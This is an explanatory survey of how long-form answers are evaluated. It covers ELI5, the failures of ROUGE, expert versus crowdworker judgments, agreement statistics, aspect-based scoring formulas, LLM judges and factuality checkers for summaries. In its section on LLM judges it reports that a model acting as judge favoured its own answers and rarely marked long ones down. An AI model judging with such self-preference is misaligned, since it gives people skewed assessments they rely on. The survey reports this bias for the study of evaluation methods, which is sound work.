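# Measuring completeness, coherence, ease of understanding and factuality in long-form answers

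## Long-form answers and how they came to be judged

A long-form answer is a reply of a paragraph or more to an open question, usually one that asks "why" or "how". Researchers call the task of producing such replies long-form question answering, or LFQA. Many people now get long-form answers from chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to generate text from very large amounts of it. A short answer, such as the name of Peru's capital, is easy to mark right or wrong. A long answer can mix true and false statements, leave out much of what the reader needs, contradict itself or be hard to follow. Two good answers to the same question may also have hardly a sentence in common. Researchers have therefore come to judge separate aspects of an answer, and the four that matter most here are factuality, completeness, coherence and ease of understanding.

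A user of an online forum asked why stale Oreo cookies go soft while stale bread goes hard. The reply explained that an Oreo is drier than the air and absorbs moisture, while a loaf is moister than the air and dries out. It also suggested storing a slice of bread with the cookies to keep them fresh longer. Some readers will see this unrequested tip as a bonus and others as padding, and a judge has to decide which it is.

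Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, define a long-form question as one that expresses a single, clear need for information and requires several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description. Their definition excludes questions that can be answered with a single fact or a yes or no, as well as requests for personal advice, poems or code. It still leaves some cases unclear. Five people who applied it to a set of longer questions reached an agreement score of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

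### The first dataset and the first scores

The Oreo exchange comes from *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), the first large dataset for the task. It contains 272,000 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. Fan and colleagues kept a question only if it and at least one of its replies had a score of two or more (up-votes minus down-votes). The highest-scoring reply became the reference answer, the human-written text treated as a correct response. These references average 130 words, compared with two in TriviaQA, a well-known set of trivia questions. Votes are a rough guide to quality, but when Fan and colleagues read 500 of the question-and-reply pairs, they found that 94.5% of the replies fully answered the question.

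They scored a system's answers with two methods that much later work copied. One was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin had introduced for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the words and word sequences that a machine-written text shares with a human-written reference. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

A made-up example shows the weakness. If the reference is "bread loses water to the air", the false sentence "bread gains water from the air" shares four of its six words with it, in the same order, while the true sentence "a loaf dries out" shares none.

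The other method was to ask people. Fan and colleagues showed crowdworkers a question with two answers and asked which one they preferred, "considering readability and accuracy". Three workers judged each pair. Workers chose the human answer over the output of any trained system at least 85.5% of the time. One of these 2019 systems, asked how jellyfish manage without a brain, answered with a string of sentences saying that a nerve was like a muscle but was not a muscle.

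ROUGE scores and human preferences did not agree well even then. The best system that wrote its own text scored 23.1 on ROUGE-L (out of 100), and the best system that copied sentences from web pages scored 17.5. Workers preferred the text-writing system in only 57% of comparisons. Fan and colleagues concluded that ROUGE could rank similar systems but could not compare a system that writes with one that copies.

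### Why neither score could be trusted

Two years later, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed how little its ranking meant. The system was designed to retrieve Wikipedia passages and write an answer from them. When they replaced the passages with random ones, the ROUGE-L score only fell from 24.4 to 24.2, and human judges could barely tell the two sets of answers apart. Part of the explanation was that at least 81% of the dataset's validation questions, which were held back for testing, had a paraphrase in the training data, so a system could do well by repeating what it had already seen.

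They also scored texts that made no attempt to answer the question. These are the ROUGE-L scores on the validation questions:

| Text compared with the human answers | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a rival system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
| A human answer to some other, random question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another rival system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
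| The system that Krishna and colleagues built | 24.4 |

Copying the question scored higher than two serious systems, and the leading system scored higher than a human. Yet when volunteers compared that system's answers with the longest human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. The rest were ties.

Length explains some of this. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to the first tenth, the score fell to 17.4, and it climbed steadily as they restored the text. The larger cause is that an open question has many good answers. Someone who asks what causes traffic may get an explanation about road capacity or an analogy with water in a pipe, and the two will share few words. Reddit users can also read earlier replies and may try not to repeat them, which probably lowers the human score in the table a little. Word overlap has also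 done poorly in later tests. In *Revisiting NLI* (2025), a verdict based on ROUGE-L matched the human verdict on long answers 28.6% of the time. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade a text, matched it 83.6% of the time.

Krishna and colleagues also found problems with human judgment. Their judges were twenty volunteers, most of them graduate students in computer science, and the questions ranged over history, politics and biology. In interviews, the volunteers said they often didn't know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was correct, even though they could consult Wikipedia. Length also made the answers harder to judge. The volunteers spent about two minutes on each pair and struggled most when one part of an answer was right and the rest contradicted or repeated it. They thought experts would judge facts better, and Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) later hired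 experts in seven fields for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*.

How far judges agree is itself something to measure, and raw percentages flatter them. Fan and colleagues reported that at least two of their three workers almost always agreed on whether an answer's fluency was good, neutral or bad. Three people choosing among three options at random would manage that seven times in nine. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa (for two judges), Fleiss' kappa (for more) and Krippendorff's alpha (which also copes with missing ratings and graded scales) correct for such luck. The formula for kappa, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives it, is

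κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the agreement observed and Pe the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who pick between answers A and B and agree on 80% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The correction can overshoot. In *MARCH* (2025), nearly all annotators said "yes" to nearly every long answer, which pushed the expected agreement so high that kappa came out low although hardly anyone disagreed.

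### Four aspects of one answer

When people choose between two answers, they judge all of the answers' qualities together. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million such preferences, mostly from votes on Reddit and the question site Stack Exchange, and tried to predict a sample of them. The best LLM judge they tested, GPT-4o (2024), picked the answer people preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple formula that combined automatic scores for nine aspects did almost as well, at 68%. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), and factuality had almost none (0.05). These weights should be treated with some caution, because the scores overlap and software produced them. Still, forum voters quite plausibly reward well-organized answers and seldom check the facts, so factuality has to be measured separately.

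Take the question of why there are seasons, and this answer:

> The Earth spins on a tilted axis. For half the year the northern half leans towards the Sun, so the Sun climbs higher there and its light falls more directly. The days are also longer. Both effects warm the north, and six months later they warm the south.

Factuality is whether the statements in a text are true. The answer would fail if its first two sentences were replaced with "The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer", because the Earth is closest in early January, during the northern winter. The false version reads just as smoothly, so a judge who doesn't know this will miss the error.

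A complete answer contains the information the question calls for. If the answer were only "The Earth spins on a leaning axis", it would be true but incomplete, because it would not explain why the lean makes July warm.

A text is coherent if its parts connect, do not contradict each other and introduce what they refer to. If the last sentence of the answer were moved to the front, the answer would open with "Both effects warm the north", and the reader would not know which effects were meant, even though no fact had been changed or left out.

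Ease of understanding is whether the intended reader can follow the answer. "Obliquity modulates insolation through solar elevation and photoperiod" is true, mentions both effects and is coherent. An astronomer could follow it, but a five-year-old and most adults could not, so judges need to know who the intended reader is.

Recent evaluations of machine-written research reports tend to collect both overall judgments and ratings of separate qualities. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, ranked the reports within sets of three overall. They then rated each report separately for relevance, for its citations and for whether it covered everything they had expected.

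### True to a source and true about the world

Faithfulness is related to factuality, but it concerns whether a text says only what a given source document supports. The difference first mattered for summaries, which always have a source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the "2016" election. Both details were unfaithful because neither the name nor the year was in the article. The year was still factually correct, since the election did take place in 2016, but there was no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

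Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the machine summaries contained something the article did not support. So did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, because the journalists added background knowledge. Over 90% of what the 2020 systems added from outside the article was wrong, so their unfaithful summaries were nearly always false. Maynez and colleagues nevertheless argued that true additions are acceptable, and noted that the field had not settled the question.

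Use of the word "hallucination" has since blurred the distinction between unsupported and false statements. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the word first meant output without support in the input, then widened to cover any fluent statement that is false about the world.

Confusing faithfulness with factuality measurably changes results, even on short questions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people mark 900 answers and gave the same answers to LLM judges under two instructions. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support in the reference. Under the factual rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or states something specific that is false. A correct answer with a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first rule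 but passes the second. People judged 147 of one small model's answers correct. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those as hallucinated under the faithfulness instruction and 40 under the factual one. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24, so some judges apparently treat even the faithfulness instruction as a question about truth.

Long answers usually contain much more information than a short reference answer, so checking them against one would penalize the detail that makes them useful. If the question comes without a source document, the right test is whether outside evidence supports the answer's claims. If the system was supposed to answer from particular documents, faithfulness to those documents is also a fair test.

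### Precision and recall

Two ratios measure factuality and completeness. Suppose an answer makes eight separate statements, which researchers call atomic claims, and the evidence supports six. Its factual precision is 6/8, or 75%. If a full answer would contain ten facts and this one contains four of them, its factual recall is 4/10, or 40%. The other two supported statements are true but not among those ten facts, so they raise precision but not recall.

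If the writer adds four more statements, two needed facts and two mistakes, eight of the twelve statements are supported, so precision drops to 67% while recall rises to 60%. Whether the answer has improved depends on how much harm a false statement does compared with a missing one. A checker can measure precision with the answer and some evidence, but to measure recall, somebody must first decide what the ten needed facts are.

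## What experts look for when they compare two long answers

The volunteers in Krishna and colleagues' study often could not tell whether an answer was correct, so Xu and colleagues paid people who knew the subject to compare answers and explain their choices. They gave 35 freelancers a paid trial and kept 13, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field they would judge.

### The experts and their choices

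Xu and colleagues collected 20 questions in each of seven fields. Reddit users had asked them in the second half of 2021, most on Explain Like I'm Five and the rest on a history forum. The model that answered them was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its training data ended in June 2021, so it could not have memorized the replies. In 75 of the 140 pairs, one answer came from the model and the other was a highly upvoted human answer. In the other 65, both answers were human and one had more upvotes.

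Experts picked the better answer in each pair, noted whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph justifying it. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. Some fields had three experts and some only one, so the 140 pairs produced 260 judgments.

| Field | Experts | Chose the model over the human answer | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53% | 0.52 |
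| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 24% | 0.65 |

Averaged across fields, the experts chose the model's answer 62% of the time. History was the clear exception. Its questions were the longest and most complex, and the human answers averaged 356 words, against about 85 for the model's. When both answers were human, the experts preferred the one with more upvotes 62% of the time, so upvotes are only a weak sign of quality.

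The kappas are modest. If experts picked each answer equally often, a kappa of 0.40 would mean they agreed on 70% of pairs, and 0.65 on about 83%. Experts agreed more when people wrote both answers than when the model wrote one.

The written explanations show that two competent experts can prefer different answers because they value different qualities. One question was about how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once, and one of the answers compared sound to waves meeting in the ocean. One physics expert cared more about factuality and rejected this answer because ocean waves and sound waves are different kinds of wave. The other cared more about ease of understanding and chose it because the comparison made the idea clearer.

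### The reasons they gave

To see which aspects mattered most, Xu and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen expert explanations with 50 from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had judged answers by WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searches the web and writes a reply from what it finds. Xu and colleagues recorded which of nine aspects each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice. The nine aspects were factuality, completeness, ease of understanding, relevance, structure, grammar, use of examples, specific detail and conciseness.

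Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers mentioned it 20 times. One expert marked down a human-written answer about blood clots because it wrongly said that blood thinners break up clots. The crowdworkers mostly checked whether the documents WebGPT had retrieved supported a statement, so they could only check part of an answer.

Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. A judge has to know what an answer should include to notice what is missing. One biology question was why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides. The expert preferred the model's answer, which named a hormone and sun exposure, to a human answer that described a single theory. The expert also noted that both left out genetics. Sunlight is a doubtful explanation for ordinary male baldness, so the expert may have counted a weak claim toward the model answer's completeness.

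Experts and crowdworkers based their choices on ease of understanding equally often, and more often than on any other aspect. Crowdworkers were much more likely than experts to base a choice on conciseness or specific detail. Both qualities are easy to see without knowing the subject, but a short, specific answer can still be incomplete.

These counts are rough. The two groups judged different questions and different models. The experts' explanations were also much longer, averaging 174 words against 46, which gave them more room to mention things. The experts' form asked directly about factual errors, unanswered parts of the question, irrelevant material and whether each answer was easy to follow, so it prompted some of what they looked for. This probably inflated the number of mentions more than the number of decisive ones, since the form did not tell the experts which aspect should decide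 their preference.

The evidence also comes from one outdated model, English-language forum questions and a small number of people. Later models make fewer crude mistakes, so the relative importance of each aspect may have changed. The main lesson, that experts and non-experts notice different faults, probably depends less on the model.

### Could software predict the choices?

Expert judgments are slow and expensive, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether software could replace them. They combined their own data with earlier comparisons from Krishna and colleagues and from WebGPT, which gave 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, 854 of coherence and 469 of factuality. They scored both answers in each pair with twelve automatic metrics and counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer that people had preferred, which random guessing would do half the time.

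Choosing the longer answer matched the experts' preference on 68% of the pairs they judged. ROUGE, a word-overlap score, matched it on 58%. The best metric, a GPT-3 model trained on thousands of WebGPT preferences, matched it on 69%, barely better than choosing the longer answer. The experts agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs.

Length is not a reliable measure of quality. Experts preferred the longer answer in only 48% to 61% of the other comparisons of overall quality, and in one set of coherence judgments they preferred the shorter answer 62% of the time. They may have favored longer answers because those tended to be more complete, but the study can't separate the effect of length from that of completeness.

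Metrics aimed at one aspect did somewhat better on that aspect. QAFactEval, which was built to check summaries against their source, agreed with people on 69% of the factuality comparisons in one set. This was the best result of any metric, though the set had only 149 pairs. On overall quality, it agreed with them only 50% to 54% of the time. It also needs documents to check against, which are not always available or reliable.

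In a small pilot, Xu and colleagues tested a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, as a judge on 49 easy cases, where all the experts had agreed. It chose the experts' answer on all 13 history questions but only 8 of the 13 physics questions. LLM judges like this one have since replaced most of the older metrics.

### Which aspects later studies measured

Xu and colleagues urged others to measure completeness and ease of understanding. Their claim that nobody had ever evaluated ease of understanding for long-form answers was too strong, because WebGPT's raters already had to consider whether an answer was easy to follow when judging coherence. Research on search engines had gone further. In *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering*, Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues (2021) had people rate completeness, readability and ten other aspects.

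In their design, the people who asked the questions also judged the answers, an advantage that later work has mostly given up. Twelve participants wrote 28 questions each, most of them from their own search histories. Each question received one answer from another participant and one from Google's results page. The asker then rated how useful each answer was and how far each of the twelve aspects applied to it.

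For the open questions, relevance and completeness correlated most strongly with usefulness, at 0.65 each (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Correctness reached 0.60, coherence 0.51 and readability 0.37. Answers that askers found useless were more often incomplete or short on detail than wrong or off topic.

Differences in definition and method may explain why the figure for readability is low when ease of understanding was the most decisive aspect for the experts of 2023. Cambazoglu and colleagues defined a readable answer as one that is "fluently written", but a fluent answer can still be too hard for the reader to understand. A correlation also covers every answer, whereas a decisive aspect determines the choice between two particular answers, which may be equally correct. The people who wrote the answers also predicted how useful their answers would be, but these predictions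 had a correlation of only 0.16 with the askers' ratings, so the writers were evidently poor judges of what the reader needed.

Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, collected ratings on a larger scale. They used 300 questions from ELI5, each with two answers by Reddit users and two by ChatGPT, one of the ChatGPT answers being in a casual style. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 1,200 answers for factuality, amount of information, formality and overall acceptability. They had ten web pages to check facts against, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74. The scale for information runs from −1 (not enough) through 0 (sufficient) to 1 (too much), so an answer can be marked down for padding as well as gaps.

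Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate 2,079 answers by seven language models for correctness and informativeness. They used these ratings to test LLM judges, and found three problems:

- **Length.** LLM judges rarely gave low scores to long answers, a habit the human raters did not share.
- **Self-preference.** Claude 3.5 beat GPT-4o in 81% of comparisons when Claude 3.5 was the judge, 66% when GPT-4o was and 59% when Gemini 2.0 was.
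- **Instructions.** More detailed scoring instructions raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.55 on one dataset, but slightly lowered it on another.

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) objected that the 2023 study was small, covered only English, did not allow ties and gave experts no trustworthy reference answer. Their own benchmark has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese, drawn from exams and Reddit. Annotators listed the key information in a reference answer that experts had checked, then chose the answer that contained more of it or declared a tie. Two annotators judged each pair, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.65.

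The reference makes judging more consistent, but annotators could disregard anything outside it. This may help explain why the length rule, which picks the longer answer, was right on only 43% of the English comparisons. The rule can also almost never produce a tie, which counts against it. Human judges who had not made the original labels were right 83% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese, while the best automatic judges reached 67% and 59%. When people had called a tie, the best LLM judges agreed only 9% of the time in English and 15% in Chinese. The judges were models from 2023 to early 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

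Jahan and colleagues measured more aspects than the other recent studies, but they used software instead of people. The table shows how the five studies cover the four aspects, in the studies' own words.

| Study | Who scored the aspects | Factuality | Completeness | Coherence | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambazoglu and colleagues | The people who asked | correctness, factuality | completeness, comprehensiveness | coherency | readability |
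| Kamoda and colleagues | Crowdworkers | factuality | amount of information | – | – |
| Xian and colleagues | Human raters | correctness | informativeness | – | – |
| Fan, Ling and colleagues | Annotators with a reference | one choice covering both | one choice covering both | – | – |
| Jahan and colleagues | Software | factuality | completeness | coherence | fluency |

All the datasets measure factuality and some form of completeness. Ease of understanding decided more choices than anything else in the 2023 dataset, but three of the four later datasets don't include it, and the fourth has only a machine's rating of how clearly the answer communicates. Fan, Ling and colleagues left out style because nearly all their answers were already fluent.

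### Whether one overall score makes sense

Xu and colleagues concluded that a single overall score for an answer is "not meaningful". Experts disagreed because they valued different things, some of which conflict, such as completeness and conciseness. Metrics trained on overall preferences also did not predict new preferences well. Later work has challenged this conclusion by building overall scores from separate aspects.

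Kamoda and colleagues fitted a formula to their ratings. Each answer starts with the full 3 points for acceptability and loses some for each fault:

acceptability ≈ 3 − 2.05 × (3 − F)/3 − 0.74 × |I| − 0.34 × |S|

Here F is factuality (0 to 3), I is the amount of information and S is formality (both −1 to 1, where 0 is ideal). An entirely inaccurate answer loses 2.05 points, while one with far too little information loses 0.74. A short Reddit reply about why people dislike recordings of their own voice scored 1.7 for factuality, −1 for information and −0.7 for formality. The formula predicts an acceptability of 1.1 for this reply, and the workers rated it 1.0.

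The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the workers' overall ratings on answers not used to fit it. This is high, but the same group of workers gave both the aspect and overall ratings, and a worker who disliked an answer may have marked it down on everything.

The gain is smaller when GPT-4 scores the aspects. Its direct rating of overall acceptability correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.70. When it rated the three aspects separately and the formula combined them, the correlation rose to 0.72. Equal weights did about as well, at 0.73. The exact weights therefore added little on this dataset, though they helped by 3 to 5 percentage points on older preference data.

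Two other results support this. Jahan and colleagues' simple formula nearly matched the best LLM judge, and giving that judge definitions of all nine aspects raised its accuracy only from 69.4% to 69.8%. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts compared answers to scholarly questions side by side. LLM judges agreed with the experts more often when given a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question.

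Aspects can therefore predict overall preferences fairly well on average, but the formulas differ in which aspects matter. Factuality has almost no weight in Jahan and colleagues' formula and by far the largest in Kamoda and colleagues'. The scales differ, so only the order of the weights can be compared, not their sizes. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kamoda and colleagues' crowdworkers had web pages to check and a box to fill in for factuality, while forum voters had neither.

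Individual weights can also mislead. In Jahan and colleagues' formula, relevance counts against an answer, with a weight of −0.31, even though nobody wants irrelevant answers. Relevant answers are usually also complete and coherent, so the weights for those qualities already include the benefit of relevance. The weight for relevance reflects what is left over, which Jahan and colleagues suggest is a dislike of wordy answers.

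An overall score thus reflects the priorities of whoever supplied the judgments. Some benchmarks address this by having experts set the weights in advance, as HealthBench does for medical answers. Readers can then at least inspect the priorities, though other experts might choose different ones.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* tested more directly what overall preferences are good for. It examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for research reports on computer science questions, which uses an LLM judge to score four things:

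- **Answer recall:** how much of the necessary content the report covers.
- **Answer relevance:** how many of its paragraphs address the question.
- **Citation precision:** how many of its citations support the claims they accompany.
- **Citation recall:** how many of its claims have full support from their citations.

The benchmark's overall score is the average of its scores for completeness, coherence, ease of understanding and factuality. Experts ranked reports from six systems on 200 questions, with two experts judging each set of three reports. When comparing any two reports, the two experts gave the same verdict only 55% of the time, partly because it counts as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other slightly prefers one report. With half credit for such cases, agreement rises to 83%. The benchmark's overall score matched an expert's verdict 52% of the time, almost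 as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Averages over many reports matched the experts' judgments better than verdicts on single reports did. The study compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the six systems, the tau between the benchmark's ranking and the experts' was 0.40, or 0.60 on the pairs where the experts agreed. For single reports, it was 0.25. Much of the mismatch came from Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the tau for systems rose to 0.70. The researchers suspect that their reformatting of Elicit's reports lowered the experts' opinion of them.

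These figures also depend on which systems are compared. When the study kept only one strong system and one weak one, the experts agreed 73% of the time and the benchmark matched them 84% of the time. When it kept only the two strongest, the benchmark matched the experts 43% of the time. So a high agreement figure may just mean that the differences were easy to see.

Experts' overall preferences were of little use for checking a score that measures a single aspect of an answer. In a smaller test, four experts judged reports on 20 questions close to their own specialties. The benchmark's score for answer recall matched their overall preferences 25% of the time, with a tau of zero. The same experts also rated how well each report covered what they expected, and the score matched those ratings 58% of the time, with a tau of 0.49. The score did measure coverage to a fair degree, but the experts'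 preferences also depended on other things.

Those other things varied between experts. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Xu and colleagues' two physics experts had split in a similar way over the ocean waves. With only five experts, the study can't show how common each set of priorities is, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is stable personal taste, which hiring more careful judges would not remove.

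The study recommends using overall preferences to rank systems, and asking judges about one aspect at a time to check whether a score for that aspect works. The second approach takes longer, at about 90 minutes for a set of three reports instead of 45 to 50.

Experts did not agree with the LLM judge more often when they knew the topic better. The benchmark's overall score matched their preferences 57% of the time on questions they had written themselves, about topics they knew intimately, compared with 65% on questions that were only close to their field. The LLM judge's preferences are apparently closer to those of a well-informed researcher than to those of a specialist. Both percentages come from small samples, of 75 and 60 pairs of reports.

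## How factuality checking moved from summaries to long answers

Researchers first worked out how to check machine-written text by testing whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarized. Checkers for long answers reuse much of this work, but they have to find their own evidence.

### Kinds of error in summaries

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted factual errors into types that ordinary annotators could recognize. Their examples all come from one text about vaccines. According to this text, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce it, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, then run successful trials. Scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready in the year the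 text was written, although trials have begun. The examples below are slightly reworded.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
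| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Scientists had to run successful trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |

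A seventh type covers sentences so ungrammatical that they mean nothing.

Three crowdworkers labeled each sentence of 2,250 machine-written summaries, and 60% of the summaries contained at least one error. The most common errors were out-of-article and entity errors in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and entity and coreference errors in longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The strongest models of the time made fewer errors within a single statement but still made errors in the connections between statements.

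Workers agreed moderately on whether a sentence was factual, with a kappa of 0.58. When all three thought a sentence was wrong, their kappa for the type of error was only 0.39. These labels later became the standard for testing automatic checkers, so the disagreement affects the checkers' scores.

### Three ways to compare a summary with its article

Many early checkers used natural language inference, or NLI. An NLI model estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. An article should entail a faithful summary of it, so checkers could use NLI to test summaries. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test in which an off-the-shelf NLI model was right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most NLI training data consists of pairs of single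 sentences, and articles are much longer, so researchers tried comparing smaller pieces.

A toy example in *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows how the methods differ. The article is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks."

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, used the smallest pieces. A dependency arc is a grammatical link between two words. In the summary, one arc links "beat" to its subject, "Knicks", and another links it to its object, "Bucks". The method has three steps:

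1. A parser lists the arcs in the summary sentence, leaving out those with little meaning, such as arcs to punctuation marks.
2. A neural network reads the source and the summary sentence together and estimates, for each arc, the probability that the source entails that relation.
3. The sentence's score is the average over its arcs:

F(h, x) = (1 / |d(h)|) × Σ Fa(a, x)

Here x is the source, h the summary sentence, d(h) the set of its arcs and Fa(a, x) the probability for arc a. A perfect checker would give the "Knicks" arc 1 and the "Bucks" arc 0, for an average of 0.5, and the 0 would show which word was wrong. Strictly, one unsupported arc makes a sentence unfaithful, so Goyal and Durrett tried scoring each sentence by its lowest arc score, but the results were unstable.

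They could not easily get people to label arcs, so they created labels from paraphrases. They labeled every arc in a good paraphrase as entailed, and arcs that appeared only in the worst outputs of a paraphrasing program as not entailed. On 100 sentence pairs, these labels matched hand-made ones 82% of the time.

In a test of 373 cases, each pairing a correct and an incorrect summary sentence for the same text, the arc method picked the correct sentence 83.6% of the time and people did so 83.9% of the time. The best NLI model working on whole sentences reached 82.0%, but the arc method was about 10 percentage points better when both approaches were trained on the same sentences.

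The method cannot detect omissions, and neither can any other check that looks only at what a text contains. If the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the summary is "In the morning", every arc in the summary has support, so the score is high.

Laban and colleagues kept whole sentences but compared them one pair at a time. In their example, a table shows the probability that each of the article's four sentences entails each of the summary's three.

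| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column is the most support that any article sentence gives that summary sentence. These three values average 0.67, and the third sentence is the problem, with a score of only 0.04. When the same NLI model processed the whole article and the whole summary at once, it gave the summary a probability of 0.91 and missed the error. However, the pairwise method may underrate a faithful summary sentence that combines facts from two article sentences, because neither fully supports it alone.

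Fabbri and colleagues checked summaries by asking questions, an approach that Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had helped to establish. If a summary is faithful, it should give the same answers as the article. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a phrase from the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. Have a model write a question that this phrase answers: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
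3. Have another model answer the question from the article: "the Rockets".
4. Score how well the two answers match. Here the score is 0.20.

The overall score is the average over the questions. A question scores zero if it can't be answered from the article. The method discards any question that can't be answered even from the summary, because the question itself is then probably faulty. The entailment method also catches the error, with a highest support of 0.08, but the reader can see from the question what went wrong. Fabbri and colleagues found that the two methods catch partly different errors and worked better together than either did alone.

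Many checkers learn from examples, but labeled errors are scarce. *AMRFACT* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) created them by altering correct summaries. It converted each summary into a graph of its meaning, changed one part and converted the graph back into text. For example, a sentence saying that the tennis player Martina Hingis had ended a two-year ban was changed to say that she had begun it. Only 3.7% of the resulting errors were discourse link errors, and none were coreference errors, because each summary was a single sentence. A checker trained on this data therefore sees few examples of errors in how statements relate to each other.

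LLMs can do the same job without special training. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4 to assign each summary sentence one of Pagnoni and colleagues' error types, "other error" or "no error", and to give a reason. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences with no error. GPT-4 spotted faulty sentences with a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on faulty and on correct sentences. For whole summaries, however, FineSurE's scores matched human judgments only about as well as those of older methods, with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.83 for SummaC and 0.84 for QAFactEval. The main benefit is that the LLM labels every sentence and explains its label.

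### How far to trust current checkers

The scores above come from models that are now out of date. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that leading general-purpose LLMs, given a few worked examples, ranked highest among the checkers it tested. It also found that mistakes and ambiguities in the test labels could substantially change the ranking, so a small difference between two checkers may reflect the labels more than the checkers' accuracy. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes LLM judges as agreeing closely with people but costing more per check, which is why researchers still develop smaller checkers.

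Average scores for a system can also mislead. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic metrics misjudge factual accuracy inconsistently from one system to another. If a metric underrates one system and overrates another, the worse system can score higher. The study covered only claims checked against a single document, which is the easier case.

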